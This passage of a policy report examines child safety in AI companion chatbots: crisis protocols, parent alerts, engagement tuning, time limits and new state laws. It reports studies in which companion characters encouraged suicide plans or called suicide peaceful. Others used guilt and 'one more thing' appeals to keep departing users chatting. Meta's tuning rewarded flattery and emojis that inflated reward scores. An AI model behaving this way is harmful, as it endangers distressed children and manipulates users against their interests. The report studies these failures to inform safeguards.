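Specialists differ on whether the chat should then continue. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) reports that more than 75 clinicians reviewed its assistant's answers to teenagers, and that Meta is using their comments to keep the assistant from ending such conversations too abruptly. By contrast, the April 2026 version of a California bill would require a pause after two credible statements of crisis within 72 hours, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026).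 GovBuddy's *AB 1988* gives the bill's rationale, that a pause can interrupt brooding and make a person less impulsive. That reasoning draws on crisis counselling, where a counsellor is present during the pause. A child whose chat stops at midnight may be alone, so much depends on whether she uses the crisis line she would also be shown under the bill.

Whether or not the chat continues, the child needs an easy way to reach a person. In the United States, anyone can call or text 988, the national crisis line. A button that starts the call is easier for a distressed child to use than a number at the end of a long paragraph. The operator also has to show each child a crisis line that works in their country.

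Finally, the service decides whether to alert a parent or the emergency services, and records what it detected and did so that the operator can check whether the protocol worked. California's SB 243 also requires operators to report annually to the state on crisis notifications, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025).

### How characters behave in a crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026 by a team mostly from Singapore's media regulator, compared AI characters with general assistants. A language model played six users, including a 13-year-old girl and a 17-year-old boy. In half the conversations the user had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and in the other half the user had a plan. Each of the eight chatbots had 120 conversations of 20 turns.

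The four companion chatbots were Replika and three Character.AI characters (Best Friend, Bully Cheerleader and Therapist). The other four were general assistants. The model GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply recognised the risk. It also checked for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as presenting suicide as peaceful, and seven protective ones, such as giving a crisis line. A reply could receive more than one label for harmful behaviour.

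| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful labels | Average harmful labels, thoughts only | Average harmful labels, with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Therapist | 92.5% | 12 | 18 |
| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | 86.7% | 15 | 20 |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 85.0% | 11 | 21 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 9 | 15 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3 | 1 |
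| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | Under 2 | Under 2 |

The companions did worst when the danger was greatest. Character.AI's characters fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% of those involving a plan. In 71% of the planning conversations, a companion presented suicide as peaceful or normal, encouraged the plan or gave harmful practical information. When a simulated elderly widow said she was about to act, Replika replied as if wishing her a good night.

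The results were little better for the teenage users. When the 13-year-old had a plan, companions averaged 16 harmful labels per conversation and general assistants about 6. For the 17-year-old, the averages were 18 and 5.

Liao, Lim and colleagues found that companions referred users to crisis help in 5.4% of conversations about suicidal thoughts and 17.9% of those involving a plan, while the assistants did so in 82.9% and 96.7%. They did not report checking whether the services worked. They also judged only the chatbot's replies, so a pop-up outside the conversation may not have counted.

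The study did not score whether characters left their roles, but its excerpts include some that stayed in role. A character called Best Friend kept narrating the feelings of a man called Marcus while users described their plans. In one of those chats, Character.AI's content filter did not interrupt until the 18th turn, and the character then resumed its harmful replies.

A chatbot could recognise a crisis and still respond harmfully. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but was among the most harmful chatbots. In one reply, it gave the 13-year-old two crisis lines and told her she was allowed to wish she could vanish. Claude and GPT-5.5 each asked her in their first reply whether she was thinking of hurting herself.

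The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because six experts reviewed the definitions of the labels but did not check how the judge applied them. A third of the experts disagreed with the definition of "replacing professional care", the harm that increased most between the stages. Without that label, the companions' average still rises from about 9 to 13. The judge and GPT-5.5 come from the same company, but Claude scored better than GPT-5.5, so bias towards that company's models is unlikely to explain the gap between assistants and characters.

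The paper does not give the ages listed on the test accounts. Character.AI had already closed open-ended chat to minors, so the Character.AI results probably show what a teenager who passed as an adult would encounter. The simulated users wrote in the languages and slang of Singapore, which may have affected how well the chatbots understood them.

### Whether a model can judge a crisis conversation

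Operators can't ask clinicians to read every test conversation, so they need to know how far to trust an AI model to judge them. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examines this for VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. The test scores whether a chatbot detects a possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human care, is supportive and respects the limits of AI. The researchers work for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test.

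The team simulated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians and the model judges rated each conversation. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the main judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81.

That is good enough to compare chatbots, but not to declare one safe. The four judges missed 15% to 23% of the behaviour that the clinicians' consensus rated as having high potential for harm. The clinicians themselves sometimes disagreed sharply. In their most common kind of disagreement, one saw best practice where another saw high potential for harm.

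The simulated users were less convincing than the judges. Clinicians typically rated the realism of the simulated users' writing 3 out of 5, and some found it repetitive. When clinicians rated how openly a user disclosed suicidal thoughts, only 36.5% of their ratings matched what the designers intended. Guarded users are the hardest to recognise, so a test with too few of them will make a chatbot look safer than it is.

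Even so, according to the main judge, the chatbot failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or in danger in half of the conversations. This study ran VERA-MH only on general assistants, so an operator would still have to run it on its own characters.

### Tests with teenage personas

*Common Sense Media Finds Major AI Chatbots Unsafe for Teen Mental Health Support* describes a November 2025 test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teenage accounts where possible. The full report, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), found that the chatbots often responded well to a clear mental health prompt in a short exchange. In longer conversations, they became distracted and missed hints scattered through them. An operator that tests only single messages could therefore approve a protocol that fails in ordinary use.

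A newer test covers ChatGPT's teen mode, which OpenAI announced in August in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), three psychiatrists decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource. According to Fowler's *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026), ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its answers to those prompts before the launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific professional fell from 68% to 58%, although ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teen mode may not have caused the decline.

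The Institute also tested alerts to parents. Its staff posed as four teenagers in crisis, aged 13 to 17, on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and included explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert. Two accounts that testers used for weeks produced four alerts. Two of these came before the launch, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other after three days. The two after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on those subjects.

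The Institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. When OpenAI reviewed the draft, it offered another possible explanation, that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. This explains only some of the missing alerts, because some of the new accounts had been linked for longer and still produced none. The delay is also a serious gap in itself, because a worried parent may link the accounts on the same evening that a child is in danger.

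The headline of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes the alerts look even worse than the test results do, because psychiatrists judged that 251 of the prompts needed a crisis resource, and a parent would not want a separate alert for each. But the alerts did not repeat when the testers kept discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and they did not include the time of the conversation that triggered them. The Institute reports that some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

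### What operators do now

Since July 2026 Meta has alerted parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account if the teenager appears to discuss suicide or self-harm with Meta AI, its general assistant. The alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. An AI system flags conversations, and a person reviews each one before Meta contacts the parent. If the teenager's intent is unclear, Meta sends the alert and accepts that some will be false alarms.

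Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or teenager talking to Meta AI seems to be at imminent risk. It already does this for Facebook and Instagram posts, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in the year before the announcement. Meta doesn't report how many of these referrals reached someone in real danger.

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes a similar process, in which software detects possible self-harm and a small trained team reviews the case. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts a linked parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) adds that the company would rather raise some false alarms than stay silent. Parents can't normally read the chats. In *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*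 (2025), OpenAI promises to share only what a parent or emergency responder needs to protect the teenager.

The company has since extended its alerts to cover eating disorders. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* says the alerts also cover linked accounts that the company has deactivated over violent threats.

Character.AI announced a simpler measure in October 2024, a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line when they type certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. Like other keyword filters, it would probably miss a child who only hints at these thoughts. The pop-up also doesn't change the character's next reply, which is a serious limitation given how Character.AI's characters behaved in the Singapore study.

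Neither Meta nor OpenAI gives a false alarm rate in these announcements. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports that, according to OpenAI, about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users in October 2025. OpenAI also admitted that ChatGPT failed to direct people to resources such as helplines 9% of the time. Both percentages cover users of all ages.

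A hypothetical example shows why people review the flags. Suppose a service has a million linked teenagers and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, show signs of planning in a given week. If the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, it will flag 1,350 teenagers correctly and about 5,000 by mistake. Without review, nearly four in five alerts would frighten a family needlessly. At ten minutes a case, review would take about 26 full-time staff, with shifts on nights and weekends to catch urgent cases.

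### A parent or a crisis line

Adam's Law requires an operator to do at least one of two things once it determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child. If the child's account is linked to a parent's, the operator can notify the parent as soon as practicable, provided this doesn't risk serious harm to the child. If it does notify the parent, it must also tell the child. The other option is to give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988 or an equivalent crisis line.

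An operator can therefore comply without telling a parent. A legislative analysis of an earlier version describes a stricter rule that required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of substantial risk. Many small operators will probably choose the crisis line, since a call button costs less than a team that reviews chats and judges which homes are safe.

An operator that notifies a parent must also keep, for at least three years, any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, and may not delete the child's account during that time. Read literally, the statute does not require this of an operator that only offers the crisis line, unless the operator knows that the child has died or seriously harmed herself. In that case, the operator must also tell a parent if practicable, and this duty has no exception for a dangerous home.

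### The case for and against telling parents

A parent can sit with the child, make the home safer and take her to a doctor, which a crisis line can't do. A crisis line also helps only if the child contacts it, and a child who has hidden her distress from everyone may not. Larry Magid, who runs the online safety organisation ConnectSafely, supports Meta's alerts to parents for this reason, although he believes teenagers have a right to privacy.

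The main objection to alerting parents is that children who expect an alert will stop confiding. Yu and colleagues found that developmental psychology experts wanted services to alert parents only in a crisis and to offer stronger links to professional help. Parents also wanted to hear about sex, drugs and bullying. The study cites research in which 76% of children's reviews of parental control apps gave one star, and children reported damage to their relationship with their parents. But those apps monitor children constantly, and angry children are more likely to post reviews. A rare alert about suicide may do much less damage. No study seems to have measured how many teenagers stop confiding, or how many get help, because of such alerts.

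Some children are in danger at home. One of the Institute's four invented teenagers, a 14-year-old, lived with an abusive father, and one of the testers' messages warned that contacting "my dad" would put the child's life at risk. The Institute counted the missing alerts as failures, but alerting that father could have been worse than sending no alert. The platform should have connected her with a crisis counsellor and had a trained reviewer consider whether to call the emergency services.

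A teenager could invent such a danger to stop an alert, and a reviewer often couldn't tell. But if the danger is real, sending the alert could expose her to violence, while withholding it still leaves other ways to get her help. An operator could prepare by letting teenagers name another trusted adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, before any crisis.

When the threat is imminent and nothing suggests that home is unsafe, the case for telling a parent is strong, because the child may die and the loss of trust can probably be repaired. The case is much weaker after a single sad remark. Either way, the operator should offer the child a crisis line, since the parent may be asleep or miss the message. It should also tell children about alerts to parents when they join, as Adam's Law requires for linked accounts. This may discourage some children from confiding, but discovering a secret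 alert would give a child more reason to stop confiding for good.

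## Limiting emotional dependence and time spent

A crisis protocol may miss emotional dependence, because it reacts to signs of danger in what a child writes, and dependence can build up over weeks of individually harmless conversations. Limiting dependence can also cost the operator money, because companion apps earn from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, which all tend to bring in more when people chat for longer.

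### How Meta tuned its characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie et al.) describes how Meta increased engagement with its characters on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Engagement means how many people use a service, how often and how much. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta built 15 versions of the model behind the characters, following much the same cycle each time, and released the last eight to the public.

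Meta first collected conversations from real users, removed private and unsafe material, and took a varied sample. Trained annotators compared two possible replies to the same conversation and chose the more engaging one. Meta used these choices to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score. The difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that people will prefer the first reply:

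chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

Suppose Bram, the invented ship's cook, could answer Ines with "Sit down, shipmate", which the reward model scores 2, or "I'm sorry to hear that", which it scores 1. The model predicts that people would choose the first reply about 73% of the time. Other models predicted whether a user would write back within ten minutes or give a reply a thumbs-up.

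Next, Meta generated several replies to each sampled conversation and retrained the character model on the best-scoring ones. It then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to make high-scoring replies more likely. Finally, it gave the new version to a random group of users, typically a tenth of the traffic, and compared them over seven days with an equally large group using the existing version.

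The comparison measured breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of periods in the week when a user engaged, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of engagement over the week among users who engaged at least once. If the periods are days and people used characters on two days a week, an 8.8% gain in breadth would raise that to about 2.2 days. If active users sent 100 messages a week, a 19.4% gain in depth would raise that to about 119. Depth alone can mislead because it also rises when casual users leave. Nie and colleagues publish only percentage changes and don't specify whether depth counts messages, minutes or something else.

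Seven of the eight public versions did better than the one before on both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, from different versions. The exception, version 12, raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%. The reward model had scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. Training had improved version 12's reward model scores more than its appeal to people, partly because it overused emojis. Meta then aimed to keep the share of comparisons won by a new version below 65%, and later versions increased engagement again.

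Nie and colleagues count version 12 as a failure because people used it less. They describe Meta's characters as serving "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but report no measure of wellbeing, loneliness, sleep or dependence. They give no results for minors and don't say whether the tests included any. Teenagers could use Meta's characters until early 2026, so some probably took part. The paper's safety checks screen for harmful content, and a reply can pass them all while making it harder for a 14-year-old to put her phone down.

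Higher engagement doesn't prove that anyone became dependent, because people also use a character more when it is better. Meta's did improve in some ways. For example, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between the second version and the eighth. But breadth resembles a possible warning sign. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults and AI dependence, found that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their use changes over time, may indicate dependence better than session length. An operator that sees breadth rise can't tell whether its character has become better or more compulsive. To find out, it would have to ask users about sleep, friends and difficulty stopping, and follow them for much longer than seven days.

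### Features that may foster dependence

Researchers and regulators point to six features in particular. The examples in the table are invented.

| Feature | How it may foster dependence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting memory | Separate chats become a shared history that a new friend can't match | Bram asks how the maths resit went |
| Claims of feeling | The user feels responsible for the character | "Café's been lonely without you" |
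| Flattery | Praise comes without effort or risk | "Cleverest shipmate I ever had" |
| Unprompted messages | The service restarts a conversation the user had finished | A notification at bedtime: "Kettle's on" |
| Appeals to stay | The user has to turn down a request in order to leave | "One more thing before you go" |
| Paid intimacy | Ending a subscription means losing part of the relationship | Bram remembers Ines only if she pays |

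An operator can produce some of these features unintentionally. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common. As a result, a model trained to predict thumbs-up learned to favour flattery. Meta therefore used its predictions to help choose training examples, but not as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

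When chatbots claim to have feelings, they encourage dependence partly by making users feel obligated to them. Harvard D3 explains that users can start to feel responsible for an AI's emotions and pressured to care for it in return. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* includes a Reddit user who felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real. Another user had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. Both users' ages are uncertain, since a program estimated from the posts that the writers were probably teenagers.

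Memory is harder to classify as good or bad. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports that people welcomed continuity in some conversations but also described companions bringing up old matters they would rather have left alone. The paper also cites a month-long study by Bickmore and Picard in which a computer program's deliberate attempts to build a relationship affected how much people liked and trusted it and whether they wanted to continue.

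There is less evidence on paid intimacy. The Reddit study lists subscriptions among the things that turn emotional attachment into economic dependence, but there seems to be no experiment that varies either payment or unprompted messages while keeping the character the same. Appeals to stay are the best-tested feature on the list.

### When the user says goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested what six companion apps do when a user tries to leave. A language model playing the user exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each one used emotional manipulation to prolong the chat. PolyBuzz's characters did so in 59% of replies, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.AI's in 26.5% and Chai's in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app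 run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a character called Jessie and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average further messages |
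|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Objects that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Begs, claiming to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The promise of one more thing made them curious, while the other appeals mostly drew short, irritated or polite answers. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they were leaving, and many did so courteously. When Jessie pleaded, one person reassured her and told her to take care of herself.

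In a second experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15, so it doesn't need an established relationship. Guilt had no measurable effect in the first experiment, but the participants met Jessie only once. The teenagers on Reddit who described guilt had been chatting with their characters for much longer.

The participants were paid adults with an average age of about 42, and the researchers call for similar work on adolescents. An extra 80 seconds is also a small harm. It would matter more if it regularly turned into an extra hour late at night, but the experiment couldn't show this because of its ten-minute cap.

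Operators can't rely on customers to complain about the most effective appeal. In a further experiment, 1,137 adults each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The reply in which the character grabs the user by the arm raised the average rating from 46 to 74 out of 100, whereas the appeal to curiosity ("one more thing") made no significant difference. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that people who notice the manipulative intent are less swayed by curiosity. Teaching teenagers to recognise these appeals might help, though nobody seems to have tried it.

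De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether companies ask for these replies or the models produce them unprompted. A model playing a jealous boyfriend could easily beg the user to stay because that suits the part. In either case, a service could detect when a user is leaving and have a guard model check the next reply for appeals to stay. To detect goodbyes, it could use a list like the researchers', which recognised them accurately with just 60 expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl".

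### Warmth over several weeks

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that made an AI more or less "relationship-seeking" by adjusting the model's internal activity. The more relationship-seeking AI increased every measure of attachment, even though the quality of the relationship declined over the weeks. These measures included sadness when conversations ended, reliance on the AI and willingness to confide in it.

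Attachment was highest at a moderate level of relationship-seeking and lower at the extreme. An operator that slightly toned down an overbearing character could therefore make users more attached. It would have to reduce relationship-seeking to well below the moderate level to be reasonably confident of reducing attachment.

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a 28-day trial in which people talked to a chatbot for at least five minutes a day. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), both the type of conversation and the choice between text and voice influenced emotional dependence. People who began with more trust in the chatbot and more social attraction to it became more dependent.

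*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a later paper on the same trial, measured whether participants would choose an AI or a human to discuss personal issues, both before and after the trial. Emotional support from the chatbot shifted these preferences even among people who had not chosen it. In the group assigned to personal topics, 43% of conversations were mainly emotional support, compared with under 10% in the group that could talk about anything. A character that keeps asking about feelings may therefore create a habit that many users would not have formed on their own.

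### Reminders and time limits

Break reminders are the mildest countermeasure. In 2024, Character.AI introduced a notification that appears after an hour-long session. California's SB 243 currently requires a reminder every three hours for known minors. The average Character.AI user, who spends 70 to 80 minutes a day on the platform, would see the hourly notice at most once a day and would never see the three-hour one.

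Apparently no one has published a test of whether either reminder gets teenagers to stop. The farewell experiments give reason to doubt that they do, because a single line from Jessie delayed people who had already decided to leave. A reminder is unlikely to achieve much if the character's next message is a cliffhanger. Operators could easily test this by showing the reminder to a random half of users, as Meta does with new models.

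A time limit ends the chat whether or not the user wants to stop. The default limits for children in Adam's Law, one hour at a time and two hours a day, will cut the longest use on any one service, but a child can get another two hours on a different company's app. Character.AI limited teenagers to two hours a day before it closed open-ended chat to them, but it appears not to have published what effect the limit had.

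Time is also an imperfect measure of dependence. A girl who turns to Bram for five minutes 20 times a day stays within both of California's limits, with a total of 100 minutes. She might worry a psychologist more than a boy who spends three hours on a Sunday writing a pirate story. The time of day also matters. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, a user describes talking to a character at night instead of sleeping, and others describe losing track of time. Blocking chat between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. would address lost sleep more directly than a daily limit, though it would also shut out a child who wants company after a nightmare. Any limit should leave the crisis protocol working, so that a child who mentions suicide in the 60th minute still gets a response.

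### Memory, notifications and other people

Adam's Law also turns off memory and push notifications for children by default, as Eichen and Leong note. With memory off, Bram seems less like someone who has known Ines for months, though she has to explain some things again. Without notifications, she has to decide for herself to open the app. Neither default seems to have been tested in a trial with minors.

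The change may upset teenagers who already depend on a character. When a character forgot a detail or its model changed, users in the Reddit study could feel that a relationship had been disrupted, and some described grief. Applying the defaults to new accounts from the first day would avoid this. Operators could give existing users notice and let them keep a copy of their chats. The study recommends letting people who want to leave take their data with them, and giving them emotional as well as technical support.

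Reminders that the character is software have a similar weakness. WSHU (2025) reports that New York's 2025 companion law requires one every three hours. But the Reddit users who felt guilt or grief generally already knew they were talking to a machine. A reminder can correct a ten-year-old's belief that Bram is a real cook, but it probably does much less for a 16-year-old who knows Bram is software and still misses him.

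In Kim and colleagues' experiment, children felt less close to a chatbot that said it had no feelings. That chatbot also used plainer language and didn't promise to always be there, so the reminder may not have caused the difference. Using such wording throughout a conversation may limit closeness more than showing a notice every few hours.

A character can also encourage other relationships. When Ines tells a good joke, Bram could answer, "Try that one on your brother." Yu and colleagues interviewed parents and psychologists, who proposed more emotional distance between character and user, questions that prompt reflection, and gentle ways of ending a scene, but the study didn't test any of these. One Reddit user reported that practising romantic conversations with a character had given them the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. A design that encourages other relationships would aim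 for this result, although in this case it happened without one. But a lonely child who hears "tell a friend" every evening may take it as another rejection.

### The dispute over New York's ban

From 1 January 2027, New York will bar chatbots from telling a minor, or implying, that the chatbot and the minor have a personal relationship. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called the measure "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country", the Associated Press reports. Yanes quotes Melinda Person, president of the state's teachers' union, who wants children to "build real human connections without technology getting in the way". On this view, even a chatbot that is always kind does harm by posing as a friend, because it takes the place of a person.

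The law is broader than some summaries suggest. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) bans flattery whatever its purpose, whereas Gioino (2026), in *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*, describes a ban on flattering replies "built to keep kids engaged". The act also bans emotional appeals and any questions about the user's feelings that go beyond a direct response. The trial by MIT and OpenAI gives some support to the rule on questions. But the rule might also stop a character from asking a withdrawn child whether she has felt able to talk to her friends.

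The law may permit the appeal that kept adults in the conversation longest, "before you go, I want to say one more thing," because it contains no emotion, opinion or claim of friendship. Begging the user to stay, by contrast, is clearly an emotional appeal. The attorney general could prohibit the first appeal by regulation if it simulates companionship or deceives minors. California's rule against discouraging breaks applies to it more directly.

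Whether the ban makes sense depends largely on whether a character can be warm without making children dependent. It clearly can when a user is leaving. People who received Jessie's friendly wish for a calm and peaceful day left within seconds, and Flourish's characters also let users go. Warmth and dependence are harder to separate over a longer period. The experiment on relationship-seeking AI counted feeling understood as a sign of attachment, but feeling understood is also much of what people want from a supportive conversation. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* attributes both the comfort and the guilt to the same responsiveness.

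The evidence therefore better supports the narrower rules. Banning claims of human feeling, pleas to stay and promises to always be there would remove the behavior most likely to make children feel obligated. A character could still be funny, patient and pleased with a good answer. New York's ban on any implied personal relationship goes further, and the evidence doesn't show that the extra restriction protects children. Its defenders can reply that an operator judged on engagement will always find a new form of warmth that the narrower rules don't cover. Meta's reward model shows how that could happen without anyone planning it.

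LaCasse points out in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that operators also have little time to adapt. The governor signed the law about nine weeks before it takes effect. Meta released a new model roughly once a month in 2024 and 2025, so a large company could retrain a character model in that time. A small company would probably have to rely on new instructions and filters, or exclude minors.

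The other disagreement is about whether long use is harmful in itself. California's limits treat it as harmful, while New York's law would let a child spend all day with a chatbot that doesn't claim to be a friend. The psychologists in Yu and colleagues' study considered frequency and duration of use when judging dependence. One survey summarised in *The User-In-Context Framework* found that frequent users tended to be more attached, and that more attached users tended to have higher wellbeing but a less clear sense of self. It did not show which caused which.

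The Reddit study suggests that it is more useful to ask what chatting displaces. One user described chatting almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Two hours with Bram is less worrying if it replaces two hours of television. An operator can see when a child chats and whether she is doing so more often, but not whether she is neglecting her homework or friends. A time limit is a reasonable precaution for younger children because it doesn't require that information. For a 17-year-old, a question about sleep and friends, asked outside the character's voice, might reveal more than the amount of time spent chatting.

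## Parental controls and children's data

A parent may notice that a child is neglecting homework, which the operator can't see, but know nothing about the child's chats. Parental controls can give parents some of that information, though every report also reveals something the child may have meant to keep private. The operator stores far more data than any parent sees, and the Character.AI bankruptcy has tested what may happen to that data.

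### What parents can control and see

To use most controls, a parent first links their account to the child's, and a teenager usually has to accept the link. The parent can then set time limits, tighten the content settings, block the service or particular characters, and receive reports. Blocking single characters does little on an open catalogue, because a child who loses access to one "possessive boyfriend" character can find many others. Blocking a whole category, or allowing only characters the parent has approved, would work better.

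Since April 2026 Meta has shown supervising parents which topics their teenager raised with Meta AI, its general assistant. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, reports that the company extended this to the separate Meta AI app in October, along with a stricter "Limited Content" setting that parents can choose. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, parents see at most ten topics from the past seven days and cannot see the messages or replies. Teenagers see the same list. Meta also states in *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) that a topic appears even if Meta AI refused to answer. None of this covers AI characters, because Meta still does not let under-18s use them.

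The topics are very broad. In one of Meta's examples, a teenager asks how to cheer up a friend whose siblings ignore him, and the parent sees "Relationships". Parents can tap a topic to see its sub-topics, but according to Meta's help page, the list shows every possible sub-topic, whichever one the teenager asked about. The parents in this example would therefore also see "couples" and "self-identity", and might draw the wrong conclusion. A message as short as "hey, whatsup?" produces no topic.

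Character.AI took a different approach in 2025, when teenagers could still chat with its characters. It sent parents a weekly email showing how long their teenager had spent on the service and which characters they had talked to most, but not what anyone had said. The characters' names can be informative. A parent who learns that her son spends an hour a day with "Psychologist" has more reason to ask how he is than one who sees only the label "Entertainment". But parents got the email only if their teenager entered their address, so families with the most to discuss may have been the least likely to get it.

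Suppose that on four days in one week, Ines tells Bram, the ship's cook character, that she has skipped lunch. What her parents learn depends on the kind of report they receive.

| Kind of report | What Ines's parents would see |
|---|---|
| Time and characters | Bram, 35 minutes a day |
| Topics, in Meta's style | "Health and Well-being", or perhaps "Lifestyle", which includes food |
| Summary of concerns | Skipped meals mentioned on four days, with advice on raising it |
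| Whole conversations | Every message, including her complaints about her parents |

Only the last two would alert them to the meals. The summary does this without revealing the rest of the week's chats, but it depends on a model identifying what matters.

### How many parents switch them on

Neither Meta nor Character.AI seems to have published the share of teenagers whose parents use its parental controls. Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026) reports that the number of American teenagers under supervision on Instagram more than doubled in a year. Without a starting figure, readers can't tell whether the share rose from, say, 2% to 4% or from 20% to 40%.

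There is reason to suspect that the share is low. During a 2026 trial over claims by 29 states that Meta had hooked children on its apps, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, admitted that he had promoted new safety tools for teenagers without disclosing that few people had adopted them in early tests. SBS reports that those tests took place several years ago, so they are weak evidence about the current AI tools. A survey by the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) found that families were more likely to have household rules than technical controls for every type of device. Rules such as "no phones in bedrooms" also apply to services that offer no controls.

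Some parents don't know there is anything to supervise. In the Pew survey, 64% of teenagers used chatbots, but only 51% of parents thought their own teenager did, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*. If the answers come from the same families, at least one in five teenage users has a parent who doesn't know or isn't sure.

Default settings reach far more children. According to Meta figures reported by PPC Land (2026), nine in ten teenagers are still on the default content setting. Meta treats this as a sign that families accept the setting, but many have probably never looked at it.

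### One alarming remark or a pattern

Yu and colleagues' interviews are the most detailed evidence on what parents want to know. The main study had 21 participants, eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. Each interview lasted two to three hours. Participants read four excerpts from real Character.AI chats by young people, thought aloud, and then explained what had worried them and what they would want the service to do.

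Parents tended to consider a conversation high-risk after a single mention of suicide or one flirtatious line, and one asked for a notification "even if it's the most minor conversation". The psychologists looked at whether a subject came back, grew more intense or took up more of the child's time. One suggested that a passing mention of self-harm might first call for a hotline, and repeated mentions for a message to the parents.

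The parents' approach requires an alert soon after a worrying message, with enough context to judge it. The psychologists' approach requires a record over weeks, so that a report can show, for example, that a child mentioned loneliness on nine days this month and two days last month.

Alerts for single remarks also produce many more false alarms than alerts for repeated ones. Suppose a child exchanges 40 messages a day with characters and a filter wrongly flags one in 1,000. If every flag triggers an alert, her parents will get about 15 false alarms a year. If the service waits for flags on three days in the same week, they will get about one in ten years, provided the errors are random. Errors often aren't random, since a girl who writes horror stories may set off the same false alarm every evening. Waiting for a third day would also be indefensible if a child has described a plan to kill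 herself.

A sensible design would therefore send an immediate alert for imminent danger and a periodic summary of trends for most other concerns. Yu and colleagues also suggest combining the two. Meta's topic list provides neither, because it omits the remark that would worry a parent and has no counts from which a psychologist could see a trend. Meta's separate alerts for suicide and self-harm fill part of the gap.

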